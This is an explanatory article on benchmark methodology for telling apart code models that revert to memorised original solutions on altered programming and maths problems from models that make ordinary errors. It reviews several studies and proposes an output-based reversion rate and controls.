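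Some of the rewritten problems may also be faulty, because Llama 3.1 8B wrote them. To update an example after inverting a problem, it had to work out the new answer, and it could solve only 19 of the 100 original problems. Its instructions for soft negation were to reverse the meaning slightly while preserving the examples. If it did both, the text and the examples contradict each other, and a model that follows the examples would reasonably return the old solution. Even the much stronger GPT-4 wrote a faulty edit for EvoEval that the human readers missed. Roh and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate how much of the original meaning each rewrite kept, but they describe no human check of the rewritten problems.

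Roh and colleagues acknowledge that the hard-negation scores don't reflect real ability, and they call for tests that match the altered text. They still conclude that hard negation exposes "profound limitations" in the models. The individual programs support only the smaller claim that models released in 2025 sometimes returned the old solution when the text asked for its opposite, though it's unknown how often they did so.

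### Failures with better tests but no printed code

Zhang and colleagues avoided outdated tests in their altered version of MBPP+ by keeping the old test inputs and running the new reference solution to compute the expected outputs. Their appendix shows ten randomly chosen tasks, five from each of their two benchmarks, that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct solved in the original form and failed after the change. The appendix includes the tasks and reference solutions but not Qwen's programs, so readers can't tell from it what the wrong code looked like.

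A program can fail some of the tasks in several ways. One task is to write a number in binary as a string with no leading zeros, so 8 becomes "1000". The altered version requires the digits in reverse order, which gives "0001". A program that returns "1000" has reverted to the original solution. A program that reverses the digits but still follows the old rule against leading zeros returns "1". Zhang and colleagues checked the tasks with GPT-5, whose feedback was that the new text could have mentioned that the result may begin with a zero. The wording would therefore be partly to blame for a program returning "1".

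Another task changes the decagonal numbers (4n² − 3n) to the dodecagonal numbers (5n² − 4n). For n = 3, the original answer is 27 and the new one is 33. A model that returned 27 would have reverted, but a model that misremembered the less common formula would return some other number. In a third task, the program must check whether every item in a list equals a given value, now ignoring case. The code could fail by keeping the original exact comparison, or by crashing when it tries to convert a number to lower case.

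GPT-5 also wrote the altered tasks, one of which asks for the k smallest numbers in a list instead of the k largest. Its reference solution is correct but stores the smallest numbers in a variable still called `largest_numbers`. A measure of textual similarity would count that name as a resemblance to the original.

### The same mistakes without a published original

Models can also fail after a small change when there is no old solution to recall. For *Turbulence*, Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson (2023) wrote 60 question templates from scratch and kept them offline until they had tested the models. Each template has gaps for numbers or characters. One asks for the sum of the even integers in a list from index p1 to index p2, and setting p1 to 1 and p2 to 8 produces one question. With 100 settings per template, the benchmark has 6,000 questions.

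The tests have the same gaps as the question, so they change along with it. A correct program must pass a fixed set of tests and agree with the reference solution on randomly generated inputs. Honarvar and colleagues ran five models five times on every question at each of two temperatures, which produced 300,000 answers. At temperature zero, the 60 templates divided as follows:

| Model | Answers that passed | Templates solved at every setting, every time | Templates with some settings solved and at least one failed in all five runs | Templates with only occasional failures | Templates never solved |
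|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85% | 26 | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 20 | 25 | 3 | 12 |
| Code Llama 13B (compressed) | 33% | 2 | 33 | 0 | 25 |
| Code Llama 7B (compressed) | 29% | 1 | 36 | 0 | 23 |
| Cohere Command | 6% | 0 | 23 | 0 | 37 |

GPT-4 could solve 24 of the 60 templates at some settings but failed them every time at others. Five runs at temperature zero are nearly identical, so failing all five is weaker evidence than it sounds, but at the default temperature the number was still 21. Some of that is luck. If a model solves a template 60% of the time whatever the setting, the chance of five failures in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so we would expect it to fail all five runs at about one of the 100 settings by chance.

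A pair of programs by Code Llama 7B shows what such a failure looks like. The template asks for the sum of the first p positive multiples of a number n. These are the central lines of the two programs, slightly condensed:

```python
# p = 51: correct
for i in range(1, 52):
    total += i * n

# p = 56: wrong
for i in range(1, 57):
    if i % n == 0:
        total += i
```

The second program adds up the multiples of n that are no greater than 56. For n = 3 it returns 513 instead of 4,788. This is a sensible answer to a different, very common exercise, and without the program for 51 as a comparison, it could easily be mistaken for a reversion. But Honarvar and colleagues had published no original, so the model can't have been recalling one. A general habit is a better explanation, although it doesn't explain why the habit appeared at 56 and not at 51.

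For most templates, Honarvar and colleagues found no pattern in the settings that caused errors. When a model got at least 90% of the answers right, but not all, the failures often involved unusual ranges: two identical bounds, a lower bound of zero, or bounds that differ by one. For example, one question calls for a function that returns all elements between index 0 and index 1, excluding both. Few people would write such a function, because its correct result is always an empty list.

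Other mistakes had little to do with unusual requests. Code Llama 13B started at index 54 when asked for the elements from index 55 to 98. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a prime factor function that omits 2 when the number is 2. When asked whether a number in a list was perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors), Cohere's Command wrote code that compares the number with 64820.

Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson later extended this work in *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, testing 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. All 22 had notable gaps of this kind, though the strongest did well overall. Clear questions were also hard to write. After two experienced programmers had solved one version of every template, the team reworded 10 templates and corrected the tests for 10.

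These results make a single failure weaker evidence of memorization. A model that solves a HumanEval problem but fails after someone changes a constant might also have failed after a similar change to an unpublished problem.

### Four forms of failure

The cases so far suggest four categories, defined by a program's outputs rather than its text or its cause:

| Form | What the program does | Example |
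|---|---|---|
| Full reversion | Gives the original problem's answers where the altered problem requires different ones | Gemini 2.5 Flash returns the largest bitwise OR when the task asks for the smallest |
| Partial adaptation | Carries out part of the change, keeps the old behaviour in the rest, and gives a wrong answer as a result | GPT-4 raises the bank account's threshold but not its starting balance |
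| Overcorrection | Applies the change to cases that the new text leaves alone | A lowercase vowel counter returns zero for any word that contains a capital |
| Unrelated error | Goes wrong in a way that neither the old solution nor the change explains | Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads a passenger's age from the wrong two characters of a record |

Claude made the mistake with the passenger's age on a version of count_seniors that Llama had rewritten as a game. If the rewrite kept the same record layout, the original solution was still correct, so returning to it would have helped.

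The overcorrecting vowel counter is invented, because neither Roh and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues print a clear example. That may be because overcorrection is rare or because tests seldom catch it. The program gives the right answers for "abcde", "ACEDY" and "key", the three words that separated the other wrong vowel counters. It fails on "Apple", returning 0 when the answer is 2 in the original problem and 1 in the altered one.

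## How can a return to the old solution be told apart from ordinary failure?

Reading failed programs one by one is slow, and it can mislead, as it did with the matrixSum program that kept an old step and was still correct. Running the programs is more reliable. For each problem, a researcher needs the original solution, the reference solution for the altered problem, and the program that the model wrote for the altered problem. The test then goes as follows:

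1. Keep only the problems that the model solves in their original form.
2. Run the original solution and the new reference solution on many inputs to find the discriminating ones, where their outputs differ.
3. Run the model's program on all the inputs to see whether it solves the altered problem.
4. Count a failed program as a reversion if it gives the original solution's output on every discriminating input.

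Let $F$ be the set of problems that the model solves in original form but fails in altered form. For problem $i$, let $f_i$ be the original solution, $g_i$ the model's program and $D_i$ the set of discriminating inputs. The reversion rate is

$$R = \frac{\left|\{\, i \in F : g_i(x) = f_i(x) \text{ for every } x \in D_i \,\}\right|}{|F|}$$

If step 2 finds no discriminating input, the researcher has to drop the problem, because any failed program would then count as a reversion. EvoEval's bank account problem is an example.

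The condition has to hold for every discriminating input because partial adaptations often match the original solution on some of them. For example, the lowercase vowel counter that still accepts a capital Y at the end returns 1 for "SKY", as the original solution does, when the right answer is 0. Unlike the original solution, it gets "Apple" right. If "SKY" were the only discriminating input, this program would count as a reversion.

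Tasks with a yes-or-no answer need an extra check. On a discriminating input, any wrong answer is the old answer, so a program that always returns "no" can look like a reversion. Such a program will usually fail on ordinary inputs, where both versions of the problem require the same answer and that answer is sometimes "yes".

### How many inputs are enough?

Suppose the original and new solutions agree on 70% of inputs. A program that reverts completely to the original will pass three randomly chosen tests with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34, so about a third of complete reversions would count as correct. With ten tests, the probability falls to 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03.

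Adding random tests helps less when a change affects only rare inputs. If the old and new solutions differ on one input in a thousand, a program that implements the old one passes ten random tests 99% of the time. The researcher then has to use the changed requirement to construct an input on which the two give different outputs, which is usually easy for someone who knows what changed.

Adding one well-chosen input can help tests catch many more wrong programs. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studies programs that language models repaired after a software library changed its interface. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, adding a single edge-case input reduced the share of wrong programs that passed the tests from 52% to 11%. For the newer GPT-5.6-luna, the share fell only from 71% to 48%, but that result is based on just 23 wrong programs.

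### Two models with the same fall in score

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models each attempt 100 original problems and then the altered versions of the ones they solved:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems solved | 80 | 80 |
| Altered versions of those 80 solved | 56 | 56 |
| Relative fall | 30% | 30% |
| Failures that match the original solution on every discriminating input | 18 | 3 |
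| Failures that match it on some discriminating inputs | 4 | 3 |
| Failures that match it on none | 2 | 18 |
| Reversion rate | 18/24 = 75% | 3/24 = 12.5% |

Models A and B would have the same score, but when they fail, model A mostly writes the old program, while model B mostly makes unrelated mistakes. A programmer could catch most of model A's failures by testing the one unusual requirement, but would have to test everything to catch model B's.

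The reversion rate is the share of failures that are reversions, so it doesn't measure how often a user will see a reversion. Dividing model A's 18 reversions by the 80 problems it can solve gives that frequency, 22.5%. The reversion rate is also imprecise when there are few failures. With 24 failures, model A's rate of 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points. If a strong model fails only four altered problems, that is too few to estimate the rate well, so a test of the leading models of October 2026 would need a much larger set of problems, or harder ones.

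Zhang and colleagues also calculate a version of their memorization index using only the original problems that the model solved. But the index measures how closely the failed code resembles the original solution in structure and text, and doesn't compare their outputs.

### The test in use on models from 2026

Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, ran a very similar test on a related task. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a short program and asked for tests that the program would pass. They kept only the programs that passed all of a model's tests. Then they changed one line of each program so that it behaved differently, and asked for tests again in a fresh session.

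One of these programs reads n strings and prints how many distinct ones there are. The changed version reads only the first n − 1. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten distinct strings and gave 10 as the expected output, but the changed program prints 9. An output of 10 is correct for the original program, which the model had not been given in that session.

Across all models and changes, 23,977 tests failed on the changed programs. When Haroon and colleagues ran the failing tests on the original programs, 23,737 (99%) passed. They also checked that each of these tests executed the changed line. So almost all of the failing tests matched the old behaviour.

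They attribute this to patterns the models memorized in training, but two other causes would produce the same result. A model may miss a single changed character and work out the old output from the rest of the code. Or it may notice the change but mistake it for a bug, since a loop that skips the last item usually is one, and write a test for what the program ought to do.

A second set of edits changed the look of the program but not its behaviour, for instance by adding an empty branch or renaming a variable. The average pass rate still fell from 100% to 78.9%, compared with 66.5% after the edits that changed behaviour. Reversion can't explain the fall to 78.9%, because the old behaviour was still correct.

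If ordinary mistakes were that common, many of the tests that failed after a change in behaviour should also have failed on the original program, but only 240 did. The pass rates may include test files that didn't run, while the count of failing tests excludes them. That would also explain why only 20% of the 119,163 tests failed, although an average pass rate of 66.5% suggests that about a third would. The 99% is still strong evidence about the tests that ran, but it may not account for the whole fall in the pass rate.

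### Controls for the other explanations

Even a high reversion rate leaves some doubt about why the model failed, and a low score leaves much more. Five controls deal with the most likely alternatives:

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded original | Edits the text about as heavily as in the altered problem, but keeps the requirement | Any unfamiliar wording lowers the model's score |
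| Matched difficulty | Chooses changes that leave the task as hard as it was | The altered problem is simply harder |
| Comprehension check | Asks in a separate session what the new rule gives for one input | The model doesn't understand the new rule |
| Check of the text | Looks for contradictions and double meanings, and runs the new reference solution on every printed example | The task has no single right answer |
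| Repeated samples | Collects several programs for both versions of the problem | The failure was a chance slip |

Most researchers rely on judgement to check that an altered task is about as difficult as the original. Zhang and colleagues had four experienced Python programmers compare each altered task with its original. The programmers rated 91% of the pairs from MBPP+ and 79% of those from BigCodeBench as similar in difficulty, with the rest split almost evenly between harder and easier. These ratings suggest that difficulty changed little on average, but a change that looks trivial to a person can still be hard for a model.

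To check comprehension of the lowercase vowel counter task, researchers might ask the model how many vowels "ACEDY" has if only lowercase ones count. If the model answers 0 but its program returns 3, the model interpreted the rule correctly and failed to apply it in its code. The question should be asked in a separate session from the coding task because it draws attention to the change. Researchers have used such checks mainly with altered programming languages.

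Researchers need repeated samples for the original problem as well as the altered one. Suppose a model solves each problem in 80% of attempts. Among the problems it solved on the first attempt, it will fail about 20% on a second attempt at the same text. A researcher who compares one program per version would see the same failure rate on the altered versions of those problems even if the alteration had no effect.

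The cause of failure can also vary from one attempt to the next. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed competition mathematics problems so that the old method no longer worked. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in a particular order and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third, so the answer becomes 1/36.

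Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the altered problem in 10 of 20 attempts. The researchers attributed three of the ten wrong solutions to memorization, in which the model reduced the new condition to the old one. For a single problem, it therefore makes more sense to ask how often a model reverts to the old solution than whether it does.

### Turning three textbook problems upside down

A mathematical transformation can match difficulty much more closely than human judgement can. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, built a dataset called EHOP from three well-known optimisation problems. All three are NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best solution. Each has an inverted version:

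- In graph colouring, the task is to colour the nodes of a network with as few colours as possible, so that no two connected nodes share a colour. In the inverted version, no two *unconnected* nodes may share one. Every connection is removed and every missing one added, so exactly the same colouring solves both.
- In the knapsack problem, the task is to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit C. In the inverted version, the task is to pack the least valuable items that weigh *at least* a given amount. That amount is the total weight of all items minus C, so the best selection consists of the items left behind in the original.
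- In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The inverted version asks for the longest. Each distance d becomes m − d + s, where m is the largest distance and s a small random number. With n cities, a trip of length L becomes one of length n(m + s) − L, so the shortest trip turns into the longest.

EHOP also retells each problem as three everyday stories. Graph colouring, for example, becomes planning birthday parties so that no two former partners meet. The stories keep the original rules, so they can serve as reworded originals.

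In one set of experiments, GPT-4o didn't search for the answer itself. It wrote Python code that described the problem to Gurobi, a program that finds exact solutions, and then translated Gurobi's output back into an answer. That removes most of the computational difficulty and leaves the job of describing the problem correctly. The accuracies below are for 150 random instances of each problem:

| Problem | Part of the task that is inverted | Accuracy on textbook version | Change when inverted | Average change when told as a story |
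|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Constraint | 56.0% | −41.3 points | −43.8 points |
| Knapsack | Goal and constraint | 89.3% | −0.6 points | −7.5 points |
| Travelling salesman | Goal | 86.0% | −10.7 points | −37.1 points |

The stories lowered accuracy at least as much as the inversions, even though they kept the ordinary rules. On these figures alone, the 41-point fall in graph colouring could come entirely from unfamiliar wording. One of the graph-colouring stories, about a taekwondo tournament, is a special case because GPT-4o's code crashed on almost every instance. But its accuracy also fell by 30 and 46 points on the other two.

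The control gave a different result when GPT-4o solved the problems itself, step by step, after seeing one worked example (one-shot chain of thought). The stories lowered its accuracy on graph colouring by only 4.7 points, while inverting the rule lowered it from 60.0% to 0.7%. The worked example was an inverted problem with the correct answer, so GPT-4o had already been shown how the new rule worked.

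Llama 3.1 70B fell from 52.0% to zero on the same task, and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched off, fell from 54.7% to 10.7%. Both also lost 15 to 26 points on the other two problems, where GPT-4o lost less than 10. Reasoning models did better overall, but their accuracy on inverted graph colouring also fell sharply.

### Were the failed answers textbook answers?

Duchnowski and colleagues tested whether the models had overlooked the inversion and solved the familiar problem instead. They calculated what share of the failed answers to inverted problems would have been optimal under the textbook rules with the same numbers. For GPT-4o, the share was only 16% when it wrote solver code and 10% with one-shot chain of thought. They conclude that the failures involve more than misreading a word.

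The 16% is an average across three problems. Their appendix gives 46.5% for graph colouring and zero for both the knapsack and the travelling salesman problem. The 10% likewise averages 28.6%, 0.6% and 0.9%. Llama's solver code shows the same pattern, with 18.5%, zero and 1.2%.

A plain average also gives each problem equal weight, although GPT-4o failed far more often on graph colouring. The published percentages are consistent with 200 failed answers for graph colouring, 36 for the knapsack and 68 for the travelling salesman, across the random instances and a second, harder set. If those counts are right, 93 of the 304 failed answers, or 31%, were textbook answers. The same calculation for one-shot chain of thought gives 11%.

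The 46.5% figure probably understates how often GPT-4o applied the old rule to graph colouring. A failed answer counts only if it would have been optimal for the textbook problem, and GPT-4o's solver code often failed on that problem too. Excluding crashed code and unreadable answers, it found the optimum for about 60% of the textbook instances. At that rate, if GPT-4o had ignored the inversion in all 200 of its failures, only about 120 of the answers would have been optimal under the textbook rule. The actual number was 93, which would mean GPT-4o ignored the inversion in roughly three-quarters of its failures. This estimate is rough because it assumes the rewired networks are as easy to colour under the textbook rule as the original ones.

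The travelling salesman results point the other way. With one-shot chain of thought, GPT-4o found the shortest trip for 37% of the random textbook instances and 21% of the hard ones. If it had been solving for the shortest trip when asked for the longest, roughly a fifth to a third of its 234 failed answers should have been shortest trips. Only two were, so its failures on this problem were something other than reversion.

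For the knapsack, the count misses partial adaptation. A program can make either of the inversion's two changes without the other. If it minimises the value but keeps the old upper limit on weight, the best choice is an empty bag. If it requires the minimum weight but still maximises the value, the best choice is to pack everything. Neither answer is optimal for the textbook problem, so the count would include neither, even though both result from keeping half of the old task.

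A complete reversion can also go uncounted, because the original and inverted versions of some knapsack instances have the same answer. Duchnowski and colleagues give an example with two 1 kg items worth €2 each and two 3 kg items worth €3 and €4. The inverted task is to pack at least 7 kg with the lowest possible value. The best solution leaves out one of the light items, for a value of €9. A model that ignored the inversion and packed the highest value within a limit of 7 kg would also leave out one of the light items, and its answer would be marked correct. Such coincidences should be rarer in the larger instances, which have up to 24 items, but nobody has reported how many there are. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) describes similar cases, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash set up an optimisation problem incorrectly and still got the right value.

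The results from mathematics also suggest that a strict count misses many cases of memorization. For most of the models that Huang and colleagues tested, fewer than 10% of the wrong answers matched the original problem's answer. But when the researchers read 20 errors from each of two models, they attributed five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) and eight of o1-mini's (40%) to memorization. These samples are small, and the researchers' definition is broader than the strict count's because it includes errors where the model used an old method and reached a new wrong answer.

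In programming, researchers can catch partial adaptations without relying on a reader's judgement. If a change has two parts, they can write two more programs, each making only one part of the change, and compare the model's program with those as well. For the lowercase vowel task, one program would shorten the list of letters but still accept a capital Y, and the other would keep the full list but reject a capital Y. A change with k independent parts has 2ᵏ − 2 such half-adapted versions, which is manageable for the small edits that most researchers use.

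### When the altered text is at fault

None of these comparisons can show whether the altered task made sense. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) deliberately created flawed tasks by having GPT-4 rewrite HumanEval and MBPP problems to be incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Five researchers reviewed the rewritten problems and judged that 93% had the intended flaw. The team corrected the rest by hand.

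One contradictory version of an MBPP problem asks for the first duplicate element in an array and then says to return the last one. Suppose a benchmark included this text by accident, with a reference solution that returns the last duplicate. For the list [4, 4, 7, 7], the reference solution returns 7, while a program that follows the first half of the sentence returns 4, as the original solution does. That program would match the original solution on every discriminating input, so the direct test would record a full reversion, even though the instruction was contradictory and the program followed part of it.

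Larbi and colleagues ran the programs on the original tests, so a program for a contradictory task passed only if it behaved like a solution to the original problem. On MBPP, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B passed 43.8% of the clear tasks and 26.7% of the contradictory ones, while GPT-4 passed 38.6% and 8.4%. Someone who mistook the contradictory tasks for valid altered problems would think DeepSeek Coder had returned to the original solution on about a quarter of them.

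GPT-4's score on HumanEval fell from 73.8% to 6.7% with the contradictory tasks, and no model passed more than 9.1%. Larbi and colleagues treat this as a severe loss of performance. That description is fair if the programmer still wanted the original function, but some of the tasks they call contradictory are consistent. The original `flip_case` swaps uppercase and lowercase letters, so "Hello" becomes "hELLO". The altered text asks for lowercase letters to be capitalised and uppercase letters to be left alone, which gives "HELLO". A program that ignores the new text can still pass the original test, as with the outdated tests in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*.

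Asking a model to screen the tasks wouldn't have been enough, at least with the models Larbi and colleagues tested. They gave seven models, the newest from the Qwen2.5 family, 300 clear and 300 flawed descriptions. The best score for telling them apart was 0.47, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect classification. Human review is safer, but reviewers also need the option of not deciding. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* counts a case as indeterminate if the source text contradicts itself or leaves an important convention open.

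*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) compares successive versions of models on engineering problems with a built-in flaw. In both of its main comparisons, the newer version rejected more of these problems, but models sometimes noticed a flaw and still reported a solution. Researchers testing models on programming tasks should therefore keep the text that comes with the code. A model that points out a contradiction and then writes the original function has dealt with a bad task sensibly, but a test that only runs the code will count its answer as a reversion.

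## How often does failing code resemble the original solution, and after which changes?

Few researchers have compared outputs across a large set of altered programming problems. The most detailed measurements are of resemblance instead, meaning how similar the code written for an altered problem is to the original solution. They come from Zhang and colleagues, who first posted their paper in March 2025 as *Memorize or Generalize?* and later replaced its tasks, added a second benchmark and designed a new index. Their figures below come from the October 2026 revision, except where the first version is mentioned.

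### Changing the code before the text

In EvoEval, GPT-4 wrote a new problem and then had to solve it. Zhang and colleagues reverse the order in a method they call code rewriting. GPT-5 alters one element of the original reference solution's logic, such as a loop bound, a comparison or a library function. It then writes a new task description from the altered code, changing as little of the old wording as possible. For example, swapping Python's `heapq.nlargest` for `heapq.nsmallest` turns a request for the k largest numbers into a request for the k smallest.

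The altered problem therefore has a working solution from the start, and GPT-5 never has to solve a problem it has just invented. The remaining risk is that the description doesn't fully match the code. *BenchEvolver* also starts from the solution, but it deliberately makes the problems harder by requiring a change large enough that the old approach no longer works.

Zhang and colleagues rewrote all 378 problems in MBPP+, the version of MBPP with extra tests, and all 1,140 in BigCodeBench. BigCodeBench is much closer to ordinary programming work. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes the benchmark's tasks as covering a wide range of real-world scenarios, with an average of 5.6 tests each.

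Human raters then scored how well every new description matched its solution. The scores averaged 4.95 out of 5 on MBPP+ and 4.81 on BigCodeBench. The raters accepted 97.6% of the pairs on MBPP+ and 94.9% on BigCodeBench at the first pass, and sent the rest back to GPT-5 for another attempt. They also gave the difficulty ratings mentioned earlier, in which most altered tasks were about as hard as their originals. On BigCodeBench, they rated 10% of the altered tasks as easier and 11% as harder.

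The raters did not judge the tests. The MBPP+ tests reuse the old inputs, but the team built new tests for BigCodeBench using the benchmark creators' procedure. The team checked that each altered solution passed its own tests. This check catches tests that reject the reference solution, but it can miss tests that reject other correct programs.

A separate check is whether the original solution fails the altered problem. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *AlgoBench*, ran this check on contest problems they had altered by fixed rules, with a language model drafting the new text. They discarded 347 of their 1,212 candidates (29%) because the original solution still passed. The share was highest, 37.5%, for changes meant to make an obvious shortcut fail. Some of those candidates may have had weak tests rather than a change that didn't affect the solution, but either way a model that returned the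 original solution would have been marked correct.

### How the index works

Zhang and colleagues combine two measurements. The first is similarity. For each altered problem, they compare the model's program with the *original* reference solution, looking at both structure and text, and get a number $s_i$ between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). The structural part uses the program's syntax tree, which records how loops, conditions and operations fit inside one another. The second measurement is the relative accuracy drop (RAD), the share of its original accuracy that the model loses on the altered problems. The Harmful Memorization Index (HMI) is the product of the two:

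$$\text{Sim} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad \text{RAD} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}}\right) \qquad \text{HMI} = \text{Sim} \times \text{RAD}$$

For example, the programs Llama 3.1 8B wrote for the altered BigCodeBench tasks had an average similarity of 0.1922 to the original solutions. Its relative accuracy drop was 0.3729, so it solved about 63 altered problems for every 100 original ones it solved. The index is the product of these two numbers, 0.0717. A model that answered every altered problem with an exact copy of the old solution would score 1.

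RAD is unstable when a model's accuracy on the original problems is very low, so Zhang and colleagues report it only for models that solve at least 50 of those problems and at least 10% of the total.

Multiplying two averages has a cost. The similarity covers all of the model's programs, including the correct ones, so nothing in the formula links the resemblance to the failures. Here are two invented models that each solve 100 original problems and then attempt the altered versions:

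| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Altered versions failed | 40 | 40 |
| Average similarity of the 40 failed programs | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Average similarity of the 60 correct programs | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average similarity of all 100 programs | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| HMI | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Similarity of failed programs only, summed and divided by 100 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Models C and D get the same index, even though only model C's failed programs look like the old solutions. Zhang and colleagues address this with an instance-level version of the index, iHMI. For each original problem that the model solved but then failed in altered form, iHMI uses the similarity of the failed code to the old solution. The last row of the table shows the kind of difference iHMI can reveal.

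### Results by model size

The clearest comparison covers six sizes of Qwen-2.5 Instruct, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2024. Zhang and colleagues also had each original task reworded without changing its meaning, as a control for unfamiliar wording. These are the percentages of problems that each model solved:

| Parameters | MBPP+ original | MBPP+ reworded | MBPP+ altered | BigCodeBench original | BigCodeBench reworded | BigCodeBench altered |
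|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.2 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 57.7 | 59.5 | 45.5 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 9.6 |
| 3 billion | 62.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 31.3 | 29.9 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 68.5 | 69.0 | 62.7 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 19.6 |
| 14 billion | 70.4 | 71.2 | 67.5 | 38.9 | 36.6 | 24.6 |
| 32 billion | 75.1 | 75.9 | 77.2 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 27.0 |

On MBPP+, the relative drop shrinks steadily as models get larger, from 27% for the smallest to zero for the largest. The 32-billion-parameter model solved eight more altered problems than original ones, so its HMI is zero.

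On BigCodeBench, the same model lost 39% of its original accuracy, and its HMI was 0.114. Large models again had a smaller relative drop than small ones, but mainly because they started from a higher score. In percentage points, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 13 and the largest model lost 17.

The largest model may have reverted on some MBPP+ problems even though its HMI was zero, because the accuracy drop is a net figure. It could have failed 20 altered problems by returning the old solution and solved 28 whose originals it had failed, for a net gain of eight. The coding version of this model failed some altered MBPP+ tasks after solving the originals, including the one about reversed binary digits.

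### What the rewording control excludes

The control suggests that GPT-5's wording explains only a small part of the drop in scores on the altered tasks. If the wording alone were responsible, scores should also have fallen on the reworded originals. On MBPP+, all six models scored slightly higher on those, so the mean relative drop was 0.000, compared with 0.118 on the altered tasks. On BigCodeBench, the mean drops were 0.054 and 0.459 respectively, excluding the smallest model, which was below the 10% threshold. The largest model lost 7.6% of its accuracy on the reworded originals and 38.7% on the altered tasks, so unfamiliar wording could explain about a fifth of the second drop.

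If the human ratings are right, greater difficulty doesn't explain much of the drop either. Raters judged 11% of the altered BigCodeBench tasks to be harder. A model that solves 44% of the originals would lose about five points if it failed all of those, but the largest model lost 17. The 10% of tasks that became easier should have offset some of the loss.

The tests are a bigger worry, because the control can't reveal a problem with them. The reworded tasks kept BigCodeBench's original tests, while the altered tasks had new ones. If some of the new tests require a particular column name or error message that the new description omits, correct programs would fail on the altered tasks only, and the result would look just like a failure to adapt. Nobody has reported how many of the new tests have this fault. One way to find out would be to run programs from several strong models and read the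 cases in which all of them failed.

The two benchmarks also give the models different amounts of help. Each MBPP+ task includes an example with its answer, and the altered version has a matching new example. The function in one altered task is named `decimal_to_binary_rev`, which makes it fairly clear that the digits have to be reversed. In BigCodeBench, the function is called `task_func` before and after the change. The smaller drops on MBPP+ may therefore come partly from clearer signs that the task had changed, as well as from easier problems.

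### Which changes cause the largest falls

Zhang and colleagues sorted the changes into nine types and reported results for the types with at least 50 problems. The table gives the relative accuracy drop for two models with 14 billion parameters, the general Qwen-2.5 Instruct and the version specialised for code (Coder):

| Type of change | Example | MBPP+ problems | General | Coder | BigCodeBench problems | General | Coder |
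|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component swap | Sum becomes maximum | 52 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 393 | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| Constraint change | A loop uses every second item | 86 | 23.6% | 25.4% | 185 | 33.3% | 34.0% |
| Data transformation | Take logarithms of the data first | 58 | 7.3% | 14.3% | 385 | 45.1% | 42.8% |
| Logic reversal | Maximum becomes minimum | 68 | 0% | 0% | 50 | 36.4% | 26.1% |
| Workflow modification | Add a compression stage | 10 | too few | too few | 50 | 40.0% | 42.9% |

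The other four types are swapped constants, swapped operators, reordered operations and a small remainder.

On MBPP+, constraint changes account for the general model's entire net loss. It solved 55 of the 86 originals in that group and 42 of the altered versions, a net loss of 13. Its net loss over the whole benchmark was 11 because it gained on some of the other types of change.

Logic reversal was one of those gains. The general model solved 55 problems, up from 49, when the task asked for the opposite, and the Coder model also improved. By contrast, the hard negations in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, which also reversed the goal, seemed to sharply lower every model's score. Some of those tests still required the old answer, while the expected outputs here came from the altered solution. With suitable tests, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024 had no general trouble when "smallest" replaced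 "largest" in a short exercise.

A likely reason is that the reversed task usually has a familiar solution too. Models have been trained on many programs that sort in descending order or find a minimum, so familiar patterns can help with the new task as easily as with the old one. Far fewer programs process every second item of a list for no stated reason. If so, programmers should worry more about adding an unusual condition to a task than about reversing it. However, the smallest models did poorly on reversals. The general model with 0.5 billion parameters lost 33% on them, nearly as much as the 38% it lost on constraint changes.

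The order is different on BigCodeBench, where the largest drops in accuracy for the 14-billion-parameter models come from changes to the data or to the overall workflow. For the general model, data transformations account for 69 of the net 164 problems lost. But many of these changes insert an extra step before the main calculation, and PPM's results showed that an added step can badly affect weaker models. Accuracy drops by the same amount whether a program leaves the step out because the old solution didn't have it or includes the step and gets it wrong.

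Some of the more striking percentages are based on very few solved problems. Zhang and colleagues report that the smallest general model lost 75% of its accuracy on both logic reversals and workflow modifications in BigCodeBench. In each group of 50 problems, the model solved four of the originals and one of the altered versions. They also report an HMI of 0.174 for this model alongside the results by type, although its 9.5% accuracy is below their threshold for reporting one.

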